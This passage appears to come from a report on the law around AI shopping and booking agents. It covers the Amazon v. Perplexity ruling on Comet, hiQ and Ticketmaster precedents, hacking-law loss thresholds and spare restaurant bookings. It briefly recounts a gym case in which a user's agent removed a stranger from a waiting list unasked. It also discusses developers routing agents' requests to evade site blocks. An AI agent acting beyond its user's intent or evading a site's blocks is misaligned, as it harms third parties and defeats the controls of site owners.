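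On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. The user's own browser then requests the page from Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges decided that the assistant is a tool and that the user is therefore the one "accessing" Amazon.

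Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court.

The ruling may not protect every booking agent. When OpenClaw runs on a diner's own computer, it resembles Comet, because the diner's computer contacts the restaurant's site. Muse uses a browser in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers contact the site instead. Ropes & Gray warns that courts might treat such a design differently.

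It also matters whether the agent has to log in. In an earlier case, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that copying public web pages did not count as unauthorised access. By that reasoning, an agent that repeatedly checks a public booking page is less likely to break the hacking law than one that logs in to an account.

However, hiQ later lost under LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and an order against hiQ. The ruling on Perplexity likewise lets Amazon restrict agents through its terms of service. According to Ropes & Gray, site owners can still bring claims for breach of contract, unfair competition or interference with their property. The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

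In a comment on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points to a 2007 case that is closer to restaurant reservations. Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce seats. As Goldman understands the case, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG also routed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. A developer that helped its agents get past Resy's blocks might face similar claims, even if the users were the ones accessing the site.

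Goldman also asks what happens to users if the developer isn't the one accessing the site. A site could try to sue its users, but a booking platform would gain little from suing one diner. A private claim under the hacking law requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. If each page check cost Resy a hundredth of a cent, an agent that checked 300 times an hour all year would cost it about $263. The cost of investigating could also count towards the $5,000, but closing the diner's account would be much cheaper than suing her.

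The ruling also leaves unclear who, if anyone, is liable when an agent does something its user never wanted. If the Melbourne gym case had happened in California, Andrew would arguably have been the person accessing the gym's system. But he did not ask his agent to remove a stranger from the waiting list, and the law covers only intentional access. A court might find that the developer had not accessed the system and that the user had not intended what the agent did.

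### Why a spare booking may break no law

Suppose an agent books three tables for Friday in its user's real name, through websites that allow agents. At seven on Friday evening, the user chooses one restaurant and the agent cancels the other two, as those restaurants' terms permit.

The agent has sold nothing, so New York's act doesn't apply. It hasn't hacked into anything, and its developer may have met every duty the British regulators describe. The user got what she asked for, so she has no complaint. Two restaurants may have empty tables, but they agreed to free cancellation.

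Booking several tables for the same evening would be a breach of contract only if the terms forbade it, for example by limiting each diner to one. Even then, someone would have to discover the other bookings. Restaurants can charge for late cancellations without knowing about other bookings, but the law may limit the charge. British consumer law requires their terms to be fair to diners, and South Korea's official standard caps no-show penalties.

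A legislature could ban people from holding two tables for the same evening, but the ban would also apply to people who book for relatives. It could instead require large developers to report how many tables their agents hold and how late they cancel the extras. Diners could still make spare bookings, but regulators would know how common they were.
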